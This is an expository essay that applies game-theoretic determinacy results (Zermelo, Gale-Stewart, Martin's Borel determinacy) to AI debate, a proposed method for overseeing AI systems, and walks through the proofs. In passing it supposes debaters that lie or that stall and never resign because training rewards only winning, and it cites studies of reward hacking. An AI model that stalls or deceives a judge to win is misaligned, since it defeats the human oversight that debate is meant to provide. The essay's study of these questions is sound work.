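# Borel Determinacy and Winning Strategies in AI Debate

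## A debate as a game, and what a winning strategy is

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue about a question before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, and the judge decides which of them wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method. Borel determinacy is the theorem of set theory that in a very wide class of two-player games, including games that never end, one of the players has a strategy that always wins. Donald A. Martin proved it in 1975.

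A debate with one winner and one loser looks like such a game. If the debate has a fixed length, one of the debaters can always win, and a much older and easier argument proves this without Martin's theorem.

### The protocol of 2018

In the original protocol, both debaters receive a question and each states an answer. The two answers may be the same. The debaters then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner based on the question, the answers and the statements. The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, for example that the winner is whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each debater to maximize its chance of winning. After training, a system can state its answer without a debate.

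The running example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice, the first debater, proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this one line of argument and leaves out everything else relevant to the choice, such as beaches and the weather in February. If Alice drops Alaska at her second turn and proposes Hawaii instead, she should lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

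Several other methods are also called debate. In some, a group of models discusses a question and takes a majority vote, with no judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes these from debate in the sense used here.

Debate is designed for a judge who is weaker than the debaters. People can supervise an easy task by demonstrating it, and a harder one by looking at the result, as with a robot's backflip, which few people could program but most can recognise. Some answers, though, have flaws too subtle for a person to find unaided. In a debate, the opposing system has an incentive to find the flaw, and the judge only has to settle the last and smallest point in dispute. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language account of the proposal, compares the debaters to expert witnesses before a jury. The board game Go is a clearer example. A novice cannot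 tell whether a strong program's move is good, but a second copy of the program can reply to it, and the two can play on until the game ends and the novice counts the score.

Irving and colleagues also describe the gap between judge and debaters using complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one system presents evidence to this judge, together they can solve any problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems an algorithm can solve using memory polynomial in the question's length, with no limit on time.

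All this depends on the central claim of "AI Safety via Debate", that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The rules of the game do not guarantee this, and the paper treats it as an empirical question.

### Transcripts, verdicts and strategies

*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) observes that the 2018 paper calls the game zero-sum but does not formalise it. The definitions below adapt those in Khomskii's *Unbeatable Strategies* (2013), lecture notes on finite and infinite games.

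We fix a question, let Alice speak first, and count the opening answers as statements. A *transcript* is the sequence of statements made in one debate. The *verdict rule* is the set W of transcripts on which Alice wins, and Bob wins on all others. W can be any set of transcripts, even if no one can give a reason for its verdicts. We can also build the rules of order into W. For example, if Bob makes an illegal statement, we put every transcript that continues from there in W.

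A verdict rule assumes that the judge always gives the same verdict on the same transcript. Human judges are not that consistent, so *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines a debater's payoff as the probability of a favourable verdict. A threshold turns such a game back into one with a winner and a loser. For instance, W could contain the transcripts on which the judge would favour Alice with probability at least two-thirds.

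A debater's *strategy* is a function that gives the debater's next statement for every partial transcript where it is that debater's turn. It is like an enormous lookup table, with entries even for situations that will never come up. A strategy need not be computable. A function is computable if some program, given unlimited time and memory, stops with the right value on every input, and many functions are not computable. A language model that always gives the same reply to the same text follows a computable strategy.

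A *winning strategy* wins against every possible sequence of replies, foolish ones included. In a debate of four statements, where Alice says x₀ and x₁ and Bob says y₀ and y₁, Alice has a winning strategy exactly when

∃x₀ ∀y₀ ∃x₁ ∀y₁ (x₀, y₀, x₁, y₁) ∈ W.

In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a second statement such that, whatever Bob replies to that, she wins. The order of the quantifiers matters because Alice can choose x₁ after seeing y₀, but she has to choose x₀ before she knows any of Bob's replies.

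The two debaters cannot both have winning strategies, since a debate in which each followed theirs would have two winners. It is possible, however, that neither has one. If Alice has no winning strategy, each of her strategies loses to some line of reply, but the reply may be different each time. For Bob to have a winning strategy, a single strategy of his must beat everything Alice could do, which is a stronger condition. It can fail when both debaters speak at the same moment, as in a variant of debate that Irving and colleagues consider so that neither side gains from going first. Suppose each debater in such a debate says "heads" or "tails" once, and Alice wins if the words match. Alice has no winning strategy, because whichever word she chooses, one of Bob's two words beats it. Bob has none either, for the same reason. Apt and Simon (2022) use this game, Matching Pennies, to make the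 same point in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*. If Bob hears Alice before he speaks, he can always win by saying the other word.

Set theorists call a game *determined* when one of its players has a winning strategy. They have to prove determinacy for one class of games at a time.

The order of the quantifiers also matters in current work on debate. In the protocol from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), every dishonest strategy of Alice's loses to some strategy of Bob's, but Bob's may depend on hers in complicated ways. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) criticise this in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Their own protocol gives Bob one procedure that exposes a false claim with overwhelming probability whatever Alice does, and they expect training to find such a strategy far more stably. The debaters in both protocols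 have limited computing power. If their computing power were unlimited and the number of turns were fixed, the two conditions would be equivalent.

### Working backwards from the verdicts

In an example debate of three statements, Alice speaks, Bob replies and Alice closes. Each statement is either 0 or 1, so there are eight transcripts. Alice wins on 000, 101 and 110, and Bob wins on the other five.

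| Alice opens | Bob replies | Winner if Alice closes with 0 | Winner if Alice closes with 1 | Who can force a win from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Alice | Bob | Alice |
| 0 | 1 | Bob | Bob | Bob |
| 1 | 0 | Bob | Alice | Alice |
| 1 | 1 | Alice | Bob | Alice |

The last column depends on whether Alice has a closing statement that wins. She has one in three of the four rows, but not after 0 and 1, so Bob wins from that position. If Alice opens with 0, Bob can therefore win by replying 1. If she opens with 1, she can win after either reply. Her winning strategy is to open with 1 and then close with whichever number Bob did not say. She has this strategy even though Bob wins on five of the eight transcripts.

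A single verdict can determine who has a winning strategy. If 110 goes to Bob and the other verdicts stay the same, Alice has no winning closing statement after 1 and 1, and Bob wins every debate by always replying 1.

The procedure, called backward induction, works whenever the number of statements is fixed, each debater hears everything said so far, and every complete transcript has one winner. It labels each complete transcript with its winner, then works backward one statement at a time. A position gets the label of the debater whose turn it is if that debater can move to a position with their own label; otherwise, it gets the opponent's label. After as many steps back as the debate has statements, the empty transcript has a label. The debater whose label it is has a winning strategy, which is to keep moving to positions with their own label. The argument works even if a debater has infinitely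 many possible statements at each turn, although nobody could then carry out the labelling.

Khomskii gives the same proof using quantifiers. If Alice has no winning strategy in a three-statement debate, then it is false that ∃x ∀y ∃z (x, y, z) ∈ W. Moving the "not" inwards past a quantifier turns "there is" into "for all" and vice versa. Doing this three times gives ∀x ∃y ∀z (x, y, z) ∉ W, which means that Bob has a winning strategy. The argument does not apply to Matching Pennies because Bob's word in that game cannot depend on Alice's.

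Game theorists call this result Zermelo's theorem, after a paper on chess that Ernst Zermelo published in 1913, though this gives him a little too much credit. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated the paper and found no backward induction in it. Zermelo also allowed games to go on forever, counting those as draws, and he was most interested in how quickly a player in a winning position can force the win. Apt and Simon credit László Kalmár with what seems to be the first rigorous statement and proof, published in 1928–29.

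If the judge may declare a tie, then either one debater has a winning strategy or each has a strategy that guarantees at least a tie. *On Zermelo's theorem* (2016) proves this for every game with alternating moves and a fixed number of stages. If ties count as wins for Bob, then one debater always has a winning strategy.

The experiment in the 2018 paper was a game of this sort, played with images of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, a small neural network that saw only the six pixels they revealed. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, which it had to name in advance. Zermelo's theorem applies to each such game, so for each image and each false digit, either the honest debater or the liar has a winning strategy. Irving and colleagues approximated perfect play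 with a tree search that tried 10,000 continuations before each move. The honest debater won on 88.9 per cent of the images, while the judge alone, given six random pixels, identified the correct digit 59.4 per cent of the time. Because the search only approximates perfect play, the honest debater's losses do not prove that the liar had a winning strategy on those images, but the theorem does not rule it out.

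### When nobody fixes the length

In their summary of the protocol, Irving and colleagues have the debaters take turns up to a limit. In their vacation example, the debate instead continues until one debater no longer believes that a further statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns. It does not stop when the judge feels sure, since the judge may have felt sure about Bali before anyone mentioned the passport. Because this rule does not set the number of statements in advance, backward induction has no fixed last layer of verdicts to start from.

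If every debate eventually ends, one debater still has a winning strategy even when there is no common limit on length, as *Well-Founded Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (2021) proves for win-or-lose games in general. Suppose neither debater has a winning strategy from some position where Alice speaks next. None of her statements can lead to a position from which she has a winning strategy, or she would already have one. Nor can all her statements lead to positions from which Bob has one, or he would already have one. At least one statement therefore leads to another position from which neither has a winning strategy. The same reasoning applies when Bob speaks, so repeating it produces an endless debate, which contradicts the assumption that every debate ends.

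This intermediate case does not arise for language models if the rules cap the length of a statement. The models build statements from a finite vocabulary, so under a cap each debater has only finitely many options at each turn. A lemma that Dénes König published in 1927 states that a tree with infinitely many points, but only finitely many branches at each, contains an endless path. If no debate can go on forever, the tree of unfinished transcripts has no endless path, so it must be finite. Some single number then bounds the length of every debate, and Zermelo's theorem applies.

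If a debate ends only when somebody resigns, and whoever resigns loses, then neither debater has a winning strategy, because each can avoid defeat by continuing to talk. Khomskii describes a game with the same structure, in which players take turns naming numbers and the first to say 5 loses. The 2018 resignation rule relies on a debater giving up once it believes its case is hopeless, but a debater trained only to win has nothing to gain by giving up. Irving and colleagues consider the method to have failed if a debate keeps changing the judge's mind back and forth, and they suggest detecting this by asking for the judge's opinion after different statements.

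A limit on the number of statements solves the problem, but the judge must then give a verdict on unfinished arguments, and a losing debater may be able to stall until the limit. The 2018 paper discusses this for a debate of 100 statements about who wins a long game. It proposes letting Alice claim that the game is too long to settle, and then making her prove it by holding out for all 100 statements. No single limit suits every question. Professional games of Go rarely last more than 400 moves, but mathematicians have constructed legal games of more than 10⁴⁷ moves.

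In practice researchers do set a limit, usually a low one. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training on feedback from AI judges, compares debates of one, two and three turns. The protocol in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives each side a fixed number of arguments. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses the bounded length of debates to prove that a program replaying one always halts. If the debaters in these protocols speak in turn and the judge is consistent, Zermelo's theorem is enough to guarantee that one side has a winning strategy, so Martin's theorem isn't needed.

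The proof does not work for endless debates. Giving each endless transcript a winner removes the stalemate over resignation and makes the debate a win-or-lose game again, but there is still no last statement to work back from. The sentence ∃x₀ ∀y₀ ∃x₁ ∀y₁ … has infinitely many quantifiers, and no finite number of steps moves a "not" past all of them.

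## Martin's theorem and how it is proved

Logic alone does not guarantee that one debater can always win an endless debate, so any such guarantee must come from a property of the verdict rule. David Gale and F. M. Stewart introduced endless games in 1953 and proved the first general result about them. Martin's theorem extends that result to a far larger class of verdict rules.

### Endless games and Borel sets

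The positions in an endless game form a tree. A position is a finite sequence of statements that the rules allow, and every initial part of a position is also a position. The debaters still take turns and hear everything said so far, which game theorists call perfect information, but a transcript is now an infinite path through the tree. The verdict rule W is a set of such paths.

The draft textbook *Determinacy of Infinitely Long Games* (Martin, 2018) explains how to fit other formats into this definition. If a debate stops, we can extend its transcript with statements that don't affect who wins. If the rules give Bob the first two statements, Alice opens with an empty statement and Bob then makes both of his in one turn.

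The theorem classifies verdict rules by how soon a win becomes certain. W is *open* if every win for Alice becomes certain after finitely many statements, meaning that each transcript in W has a finite initial part whose continuations are all in W. It is *closed* if every win for Bob becomes certain after finitely many statements. A *clopen* set is both open and closed, so every debate is decided after finitely many statements, although there may be no single limit on that number for all debates.

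Combining these gives more complicated sets. A countable union contains everything that belongs to at least one set in a list B₀, B₁, B₂, …, and a countable intersection contains only what belongs to all of them. In the table's examples, debaters sometimes withdraw an earlier claim.

| Level | Sets at this level | Example of a rule: Alice wins if … |
|---|---|---|
| Σ₁ | Open sets | Bob withdraws a claim at least once |
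| Π₁ | Closed sets | Alice never withdraws a claim |
| Σ₂ | Countable unions of closed sets | Alice withdraws claims only finitely often |
| Π₂ | Countable intersections of open sets | Bob withdraws claims infinitely often |
| Σ₃ | Countable unions of Π₂ sets | there is one claim that Bob withdraws infinitely often |

At every level above the first, a Σ set is a countable union of Π sets from lower levels, and a Π set is the complement of a Σ set from the same level. After all the finite levels comes level ω, whose Σ sets are countable unions of sets from finite levels, then level ω + 1, and so on. The numbers that label the levels are called ordinals, and an ordinal is countable if the ordinals below it fit into a single list, in some order. A set is *Borel* if it appears at some countable level. Levels beyond the countable ones add no new sets, but if the debaters always have at least two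 statements to choose from, every countable level contains sets that no lower level does.

Martin proved that for every tree of positions and every Borel set W of its transcripts, either Alice or Bob has a winning strategy. Each turn may allow finitely or infinitely many statements. *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems* (2026), for example, applies Martin's theorem to a game whose moves are points in d-dimensional space. Some restriction on W is necessary because the axiom of choice implies that there are verdict rules under which neither player has a winning strategy.

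### The proof for open verdict rules

Gale and Stewart's theorem is the case where W is open or closed. Suppose W is open and Alice has no winning strategy. Call a position *safe* for Bob if Alice has no winning strategy from there. The empty transcript is safe by assumption.

If a position is safe and Alice speaks next, everything she can say leads to another safe position. Otherwise she would already have a winning strategy, as in the argument for debates that always end.

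If a position is safe and Bob speaks next, at least one of his statements leads to a safe position. Otherwise Alice would have a winning strategy whatever he said, so she would already have one.

Bob's strategy is to make a statement at each turn that leads to a safe position, so every position in the debate is safe. If Alice won anyway, then every continuation of some initial part of the transcript would be in W, because W is open. Alice would win from that position whatever she said, so she would have a winning strategy there. This contradicts the position being safe, so Bob wins.

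If W is closed, the same argument works with the players' roles exchanged. Martin makes this exact by adding a meaningless opening statement, after which the players switch roles.

Bob may have many safe statements to choose from, and in general the proof needs the axiom of choice to pick one for every position. It doesn't need the axiom for debates between language models, because their statements are strings over a finite vocabulary and Bob can pick the shortest safe one, breaking ties alphabetically.

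Martin also gives a more constructive proof, which works like backward induction without a last layer. It labels positions where Alice speaks next. A position gets the label 0 if all its continuations are in W. An unlabelled position gets the label 1 if Alice can make a statement after which every reply by Bob leads to a position labelled 0. In general, a position gets a label if Alice can make a statement after which every reply leads to a labelled position. The new label is the smallest ordinal greater than the labels of all those positions. If several statements qualify, the position gets the smallest label that any of them allows. The labelling ends when no more positions qualify.

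If the empty transcript has a label, Alice can make the label decrease at every turn. Ordinals cannot decrease forever, so she eventually reaches 0 and wins. If the empty transcript has no label, Bob can always reply so that the next position has none either, and he wins.

Some labels are infinite. Suppose Bob's first reply is a number n, and Alice then has to answer n easy questions correctly. After Bob names n, the position has label n. Before he replies, the label has to be larger than every n, so it is ω, the first infinite ordinal. Alice is certain to win, but nobody can say in advance how long she will need. Every label is finite if Bob has only finitely many possible replies at each turn, as a language model does under a length cap. The positions he can move to then have finitely many finite labels, which have a maximum, so the label before his reply is finite too.

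### Why staying safe is not enough

The argument depends on every win for Alice being decided after finitely many statements. Suppose instead that Bob wins if he says "yes" infinitely often, and that he can say it whenever he likes. Alice has no winning strategy from any position, so every position is safe for Bob. But if he always says "no", he stays on safe positions and still loses. The labelling fails too, because it has to start from positions where the winner is already decided, and here both outcomes are still possible after any finite number of statements.

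Philip Wolfe proved determinacy for Σ₂ rules in 1955. Under one such rule, Alice wins if she withdraws claims only finitely often. Her winning set W is the union of closed sets A₀, A₁, A₂, …, where Aₙ contains the transcripts in which she withdraws nothing after her nth turn. Suppose Alice has no winning strategy. Bob can then rule out the closed sets one at a time. He first forces the debate to a safe position where Alice has already withdrawn a claim, which rules out A₀. From there he forces it to a safe position that rules out A₁, and so on. Every Aₙ is eventually ruled out, so Alice withdraws claims infinitely often and loses.

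It remains to check that Bob can always take the next step, which is to reach a safe position that rules out Aₙ. If he succeeds, he does so after finitely many moves, so by Gale and Stewart's theorem either Bob can force this or Alice can prevent it forever. Suppose Alice can prevent it, and does. If Bob stays on safe positions forever, no position rules out Aₙ. Since Aₙ is closed, the transcript belongs to it, and Alice wins. If Bob leaves the safe positions, Alice has a winning strategy from that point by definition. Alice can therefore win either way, which contradicts the assumption that she had no winning strategy.

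Morton Davis proved determinacy for Σ₃ rules in 1964, and Jeff Paris proved it for Σ₄ rules in 1972. Each proof was harder than the one before, and going up one level at a time would never cover all the Borel sets.

The union of two determined sets need not be determined. Let W be a verdict rule, for debates whose statements are 0 or 1, under which neither debater has a winning strategy. W is the union of two sets, the transcripts where Bob's first reply is 0 and those where it is 1. Each set is determined, because if only its transcripts counted as wins for Alice, Bob could win by giving the other reply. But their union, W, is not determined. An induction over the Borel sets therefore has to prove something stronger than determinacy at each level.

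### Martin's auxiliary game

Martin's method replaces the debate with another game, in which the players make the same statements but at certain turns also commit to something about the rest of the debate. The commitments make the winner certain at a finite stage, so the verdict rule becomes clopen. Whoever can win the new game must also be able to win the original debate, where nobody makes commitments.

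Paris had also used an auxiliary game. Martin says that until 1974, he and others used ordinals as the extra moves in their attempts. Then he learned of a theorem that Andreas Blass and Jan Mycielski had independently proved using a game in which some moves are whole strategies, and this gave him the idea of trying something similar. In his 1975 and 1985 papers, the players commit to *quasistrategies*, which are strategies that may allow several moves at a position. His textbook has a simpler version that incorporates an idea from A. J. Hurkens's 1993 doctoral thesis. The following explanation uses the short presentation of this version in *Borel Determinacy* (Buffard, Levrel and Mayo, 2024).

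In the earlier example, Alice wins the debate if she withdraws claims only finitely often. The first step is to make it clear early on whether she will withdraw any claim at all, that is, whether the transcript belongs to A₀. Let Z be the set of positions where Alice has just withdrawn a claim for the first time. A first withdrawal does not lose her the debate, but some positions in Z may be better for her than others.

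In the auxiliary game, Alice makes her opening statement and also gives Bob a list X of positions from Z. She asserts that she could still win from every position on the list, and she concedes the rest of Z to Bob. Bob makes his own statement and either accepts or challenges the list.

If Bob accepts, the debate continues as usual. If it reaches a position in Z, it stops there. Alice wins if the position is on her list, and Bob wins if it is not.

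If Bob challenges, he picks a position r on the list. Both debaters must make the statements that lead to r, including the one Bob makes with his challenge, and then debate freely. Bob is trying to show that Alice cannot win from r after all.

Bob's reply therefore determines whether an endless debate will include a withdrawal. If he accepted, it will include none, because the first withdrawal would have ended the debate. If he challenged, it will include one, because the debate must pass through r. So A₀ is clopen in the auxiliary game, and Martin says that this game *unravels* A₀.

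Suppose Alice has a winning strategy in the auxiliary game. To use it in the original debate, she has to imagine the commitments. She makes the opening statement the strategy prescribes, keeps the list to herself, and assumes Bob has accepted it. If the debate never reaches Z, she can follow the strategy to the end. If it reaches a position r on her list, the auxiliary game would have stopped there, so the strategy prescribes no further statements. She then assumes instead that Bob challenged r at the start. This fits everything said so far, because the challenge would have forced exactly those statements. Her strategy also wins after that challenge, so she continues with it. The debate cannot reach a position in Z that is missing from her list, because she would then have lost the auxiliary game while following a winning strategy.

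Bob has a harder problem, because he does not know which list to imagine. Suppose he has a winning strategy in the auxiliary game and Alice has made her opening statement. Let Y be the set of positions in Z that his strategy never challenges, whatever list Alice gives him. Bob assumes that her list was Y. His strategy must accept this list, since it could only challenge positions in Y and it never challenges those. If the debate later reaches a position r in Z, then r cannot be in Y, or Bob would have lost the auxiliary game. His strategy would therefore have challenged r in response to some other list X. He now assumes that Alice's list was X and continues as his strategy prescribes after the challenge.

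Martin calls an auxiliary game a *covering* of the original when it comes with two such translations. One turns positions in the auxiliary game into positions in the original by dropping the commitments, and the other does the same for strategies, turning those in the auxiliary game into strategies in the original. Buffard and colleagues state the requirement on these translations as a *lifting condition*. For every transcript that can arise when a player follows the translated strategy, there must be a transcript of the auxiliary game, consistent with the untranslated strategy, that either matches it completely or matches it up to an early stop at which that player loses. If the untranslated strategy is a winning one, the player never loses, so the match is complete and the verdicts agree. The lifting condition does not depend on W, so the same covering can be used with any verdict rule.

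### The induction over the levels

To unravel W, the proof unravels A₀, then A₁, then A₂, and so on, each in the game that the previous step produced. Each step adds its commitments later in the debate than the previous step did, so for every n, the rules for the first n statements stop changing after finitely many steps. The proof can therefore define a limit game that includes all the commitments.

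In the limit game every Aₙ is clopen, so their union W is open, and one further covering makes W clopen. Every debate is now decided at some finite stage, so the argument for debates that always end gives one player a winning strategy. Translating this strategy back through the coverings gives that player a winning strategy in the original debate.

The general case has the same structure. For a countable level α above the first, the induction hypothesis is that every set from a lower level can be unraveled, in any game and with any chosen number of opening statements left unchanged. A Σ set at level α is a union of sets B₀, B₁, B₂, … from lower levels. The proof unravels these one after another, takes the limit game, and then uses one more covering to unravel the union. Complements need no separate step, because a covering that unravels a set also unravels its complement. Every Borel set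 lies at some countable level, so the induction reaches all of them.

The induction has to cover "any game" because when the proof reaches B₁, the game already includes the commitments for B₀. Determinacy of the original game would not show that this new game is determined.

Manthe (2025), in *A formalization of Borel determinacy in Lean*, wrote the whole proof in Lean 4, a language whose software checked every step. A journal accepted the paper in February 2026. Most of the project's roughly 5,000 lines formalize Martin's argument, and the rest cover definitions and basic facts about games. Earlier computer-checked proofs of determinacy for endless games covered at most closed sets.

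Manthe's Lean proof mostly follows Martin's 1985 paper but avoids counting through the ordinals. It uses a property called *universal unravelability*. A set has this property if every covering of the original game has a further covering that unravels the corresponding set. Closed sets have the property, and complements and countable unions preserve it, so every Borel set has it. It is still unclear whether every set that some covering unravels also has the stronger property of universal unravelability.

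### The set theory that the proof needs

The auxiliary games are very large. If debaters build statements from a finite vocabulary, the debate has only countably many positions, since each position is a finite string of text. But a list X can be any subset of Z, so there can be uncountably many lists. The next covering may use sets of positions in this larger game, and there are even more of those. Manthe traces this growth through the induction, where each covering of a closed set can replace a set of possible moves with one as large as its power set, the set of all its subsets. The full proof repeats this through every countable level.

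Martin shows that the proof can use fewer power sets, because one is enough to unravel countably many closed sets at once and Davis's theorem already covers Σ₃ rules without any. The proof for Σ₄ rules therefore needs one power set of the set of positions, the proof for Σ₅ rules needs two, and so on.

Harvey Friedman showed in 1971, before Martin found his proof, that any proof would need something of this kind. His result concerns Zermelo set theory, which is the standard axioms, ZFC, without the axiom of Replacement. This axiom states that if a definable operation assigns an object to each member of a set, the assigned objects also form a set. Zermelo set theory is strong enough for almost all theorems of ordinary mathematics. It lets us take the power set of an infinite set any finite number of times, but does not guarantee that we can continue further. It proves determinacy for all the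 finite levels of the Borel hierarchy, but not for level ω + 1.

According to *Long Borel Games* (2019), any proof of Borel determinacy must iterate the power set operation through arbitrarily large countable ordinals, and Martin's proof shows that this is enough. Leinster (2021), in *Borel Determinacy Does Not Require Replacement*, objects to what mathematicians often say, that the theorem needs Replacement, because one could assume that the iterated power sets exist without adopting the whole axiom.

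The result is surprising because it holds even for debates where each statement is 0 or 1. Such a debate has only countably many positions, yet proving that one debater has a winning strategy requires sets vastly larger than the set of positions.

Martin sharpened Friedman's argument about a weaker theory, ZFC without the Power Set axiom. The argument uses a game in which Alice and Bob each write out, one symbol at a time, a complete list of the sentences true in some model of this theory. A model is a collection of objects in which all the axioms hold. If Alice's list does not describe a model of the required kind, she loses. If hers does and Bob's does not, he loses. If both lists do, the winner depends on how the two models compare.

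Alice can win by listing the sentences true in a particular model M, the smallest of its kind. If Bob copies her, she can keep a winning position only by writing exactly this list, so anyone with a winning strategy for Alice could compute the list from it. The list does not belong to M, so M contains no winning strategy for Alice, and it contains none for Bob either. All the axioms of the theory hold in M, but the game is not determined there, so those axioms cannot prove that the game is determined. The verdict rule in this game is only Σ₄, so even Paris's 1972 theorem needs the Power Set axiom.

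Martin's theorem is provable in ZFC, so none of this casts doubt on it. Manthe's formalisation in Lean, whose logic is slightly stronger than ZFC, needed no extra axioms.

### What the winning strategy refers to

In the proof for open rules, Bob's strategy is to make a statement after which Alice has no winning strategy. To follow it, he has to know from which positions Alice can force a win. The proof relies on the fact that at every position she either has a winning strategy or doesn't, but it gives no procedure for telling which. It also starts from the case where Alice has no winning strategy at the outset, with no way to check whether that case holds.

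If a debate has a fixed length and finitely many possible statements at each turn, we can answer these questions by backward induction in finitely many steps. The labelling for open rules is not guaranteed to finish in finitely many steps. We can sometimes show that a position has a label by working back from a position where Alice has already won, but to show that a position has no label, we may have to rule out infinitely many ways it could get one.

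For sets higher in the Borel hierarchy, the instructions refer to much more. When Bob imagines the list Y, he has to know, for each position in Z, whether any list would make his auxiliary strategy challenge that position. There may be uncountably many lists to consider. The auxiliary strategy may itself be translated from a strategy in a larger game, which has further lists. In the clopen game at the end of the construction, Bob's strategy is again to move to a position from which he can win.

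## Which debates the theorem covers

Martin's theorem applies when the debaters speak in turn, hear everything said so far, and are judged by a Borel verdict rule. A judge who forms opinions while reading satisfies the Borel condition almost automatically. Real debate protocols more often break the first two conditions.

### From readings to a Borel rule

A judge can't finish reading an endless transcript but can form an opinion after each statement. The opinion after the first n statements is the nth *reading*, which may be a name, a score or "undecided".

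The argument that such a debate is determined has two premises:

1. Each reading depends only on the statements made so far.
2. The readings fix the final verdict through conditions of the form "for every round" and "for some round", possibly nested inside one another.

Let Fₙ be the set of transcripts whose nth reading favours Alice. The first n statements determine whether a transcript belongs to Fₙ, so Fₙ is clopen. This is true however the judge arrives at the reading, even if the judge is biased, gullible or inconsistent from one round to the next, and even if no program can predict the readings.

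The second premise combines these clopen sets. "For some round n" corresponds to the union of the sets over all n, and "for every round n" corresponds to their intersection. There are countably many rounds, so every rule that satisfies both premises is Borel. By Martin's theorem, one debater has a winning strategy.

If debaters write in 0s and 1s, every Borel rule can be described as a circuit, as Leach (2026) does for Borel sets in *Infinite Communication Complexity and KW Games*. The inputs are single bits of the transcript, and the AND gates ("for every") and OR gates ("for some") can each combine countably many results. A circuit can be infinitely large, but every path from the output down to the inputs must be finite. These circuits compute exactly the Borel sets.

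### Five rules and their levels

In the table, x is the transcript. Sₙ contains the transcripts on which the judge stops after n statements and rules for Alice, and Tₙ contains those on which the judge stops after n statements and rules for Bob. Cₙ contains the transcripts on which Alice has convinced the judge by statement n. For the last rule, each reading is a score between 0 and 1, and aₙ is the average of the first n scores.

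| Alice wins if … | Formula | Level | First proof of determinacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| the judge, who always stops, rules for her | ∃n x ∈ Sₙ (Bob wins if ∃n x ∈ Tₙ) | Clopen | Gale and Stewart, 1953 |
| she ever convinces the judge | ∃n x ∈ Cₙ | Σ₁ | Gale and Stewart, 1953 |
| the judge settles on her for good | ∃m ∀n≥m x ∈ Fₙ | Σ₂ | Wolfe, 1955 |
| the judge favours her infinitely often | ∀m ∃n≥m x ∈ Fₙ | Π₂ | Wolfe, 1955 |
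| her long-run average score stays at one half or more | ∀k≥1 ∃m ∀n≥m aₙ ≥ 1/2 − 1/k | Π₃ | Davis, 1964 |

The last formula requires that, for every margin 1/k, the average eventually stays above one half minus 1/k. This means that the *lower limit* of the averages is at least one half. *Mean-payoff Games with Partial Observation* (2013) classifies conditions of this kind as Π₃.

A small change in a rule's wording can change both its level and the winner. Suppose the judge favours Alice for one reading, Bob for the next two, and Alice for the next four, with each run twice as long as the last. Her average swings forever between roughly one third and two thirds, so she loses under the last rule in the table. She would win under a rule that only required her average to keep returning to one half. That rule is Π₂, according to the classification of games with numerical weights in *The Power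 of Counting Steps in Quantitative Games* (Bose, Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues, 2024).

By 1964, eleven years before Martin's theorem, set theorists had proved determinacy for the levels that contain all five rules. Those levels also contain every rule that a machine with finitely many internal states could apply. The standard form of such a rule gives each position one of finitely many priorities, and Alice wins if the highest priority that recurs forever is even. In a debate, the priorities could rank objections by seriousness, with even numbers for objections to Bob's case and odd numbers for objections to Alice's. The most serious kind of objection that recurs forever would then decide the debate. *Bounded Rationality in Concurrent Parity Games* (2011) places all these finite-state rules in both Σ₃ and Π₃, so Davis's theorem covers them.

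A rule that needs Martin's full theorem has to be much more elaborate. For example, a debate could work through an endless list of topics, with a rule from the nth level deciding the nth topic, and Alice could win the debate by winning at least one topic. The rule for the whole debate can be as high as level ω.

### When the judge always stops

If each debater has only finitely many options at each turn, Zermelo's theorem is enough for the first rule in the table, because König's lemma gives a single bound on the length of all debates.

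The proof of the lemma relies on there being only finitely many options at each turn. Suppose there were no bound, so that infinitely many transcripts were unfinished. There are only finitely many opening statements, so at least one of them begins infinitely many unfinished transcripts. Only finitely many replies can follow that statement, so at least one of them also leads to infinitely many. Continuing like this produces an endless transcript, which contradicts the assumption that the judge always stops eventually.

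In *Writeup*, an account of debate experiments at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues limit each argument to 250 characters. With an alphabet of 100 characters, that allows about 10⁵⁰⁰ different arguments of full length. The lemma requires only that this number be finite. The judge can also decide case by case when to stop, without announcing a limit, but must stop on every possible transcript. If the debaters could keep the judge reading forever by repeating one sentence, the reasoning would fail.

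König's lemma also simplifies the second rule, under which Alice wins if she ever convinces the judge. If she has a winning strategy and Bob has finitely many options at each turn, then there is a number N such that her strategy always convinces the judge within N statements. Otherwise, by the lemma, there would be an endless debate in which she follows her strategy but never convinces the judge. Larson (2010), in *A Brief History of Determinacy*, reports that König applied his lemma to games in this way at John von Neumann's suggestion. Bose and colleagues prove that such an N exists for open rules in general.

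So some time limit N would leave the winner unchanged. If Alice can win the endless debate, she can also win the debate with limit N. If Bob can win the endless debate, he can keep the judge unconvinced forever, and therefore up to any limit. The proof doesn't show how large N is.

Under the last three rules, by contrast, changing only the judge's first million readings would not change the winner. A verdict after a million statements would therefore depend entirely on readings that do not affect the winner under the original rule.

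Without a cap on the length of statements, a debater has infinitely many options at a single turn, and the proof of the lemma fails at its first step. Infinitely many unfinished transcripts could be spread over infinitely many opening statements, with only finitely many after each, as in the earlier example where Bob names a number n and Alice must then answer n questions. One debater still has a winning strategy, as in every debate that is sure to end, but Zermelo's theorem is no longer enough to prove it.

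### Rules that the readings cannot settle

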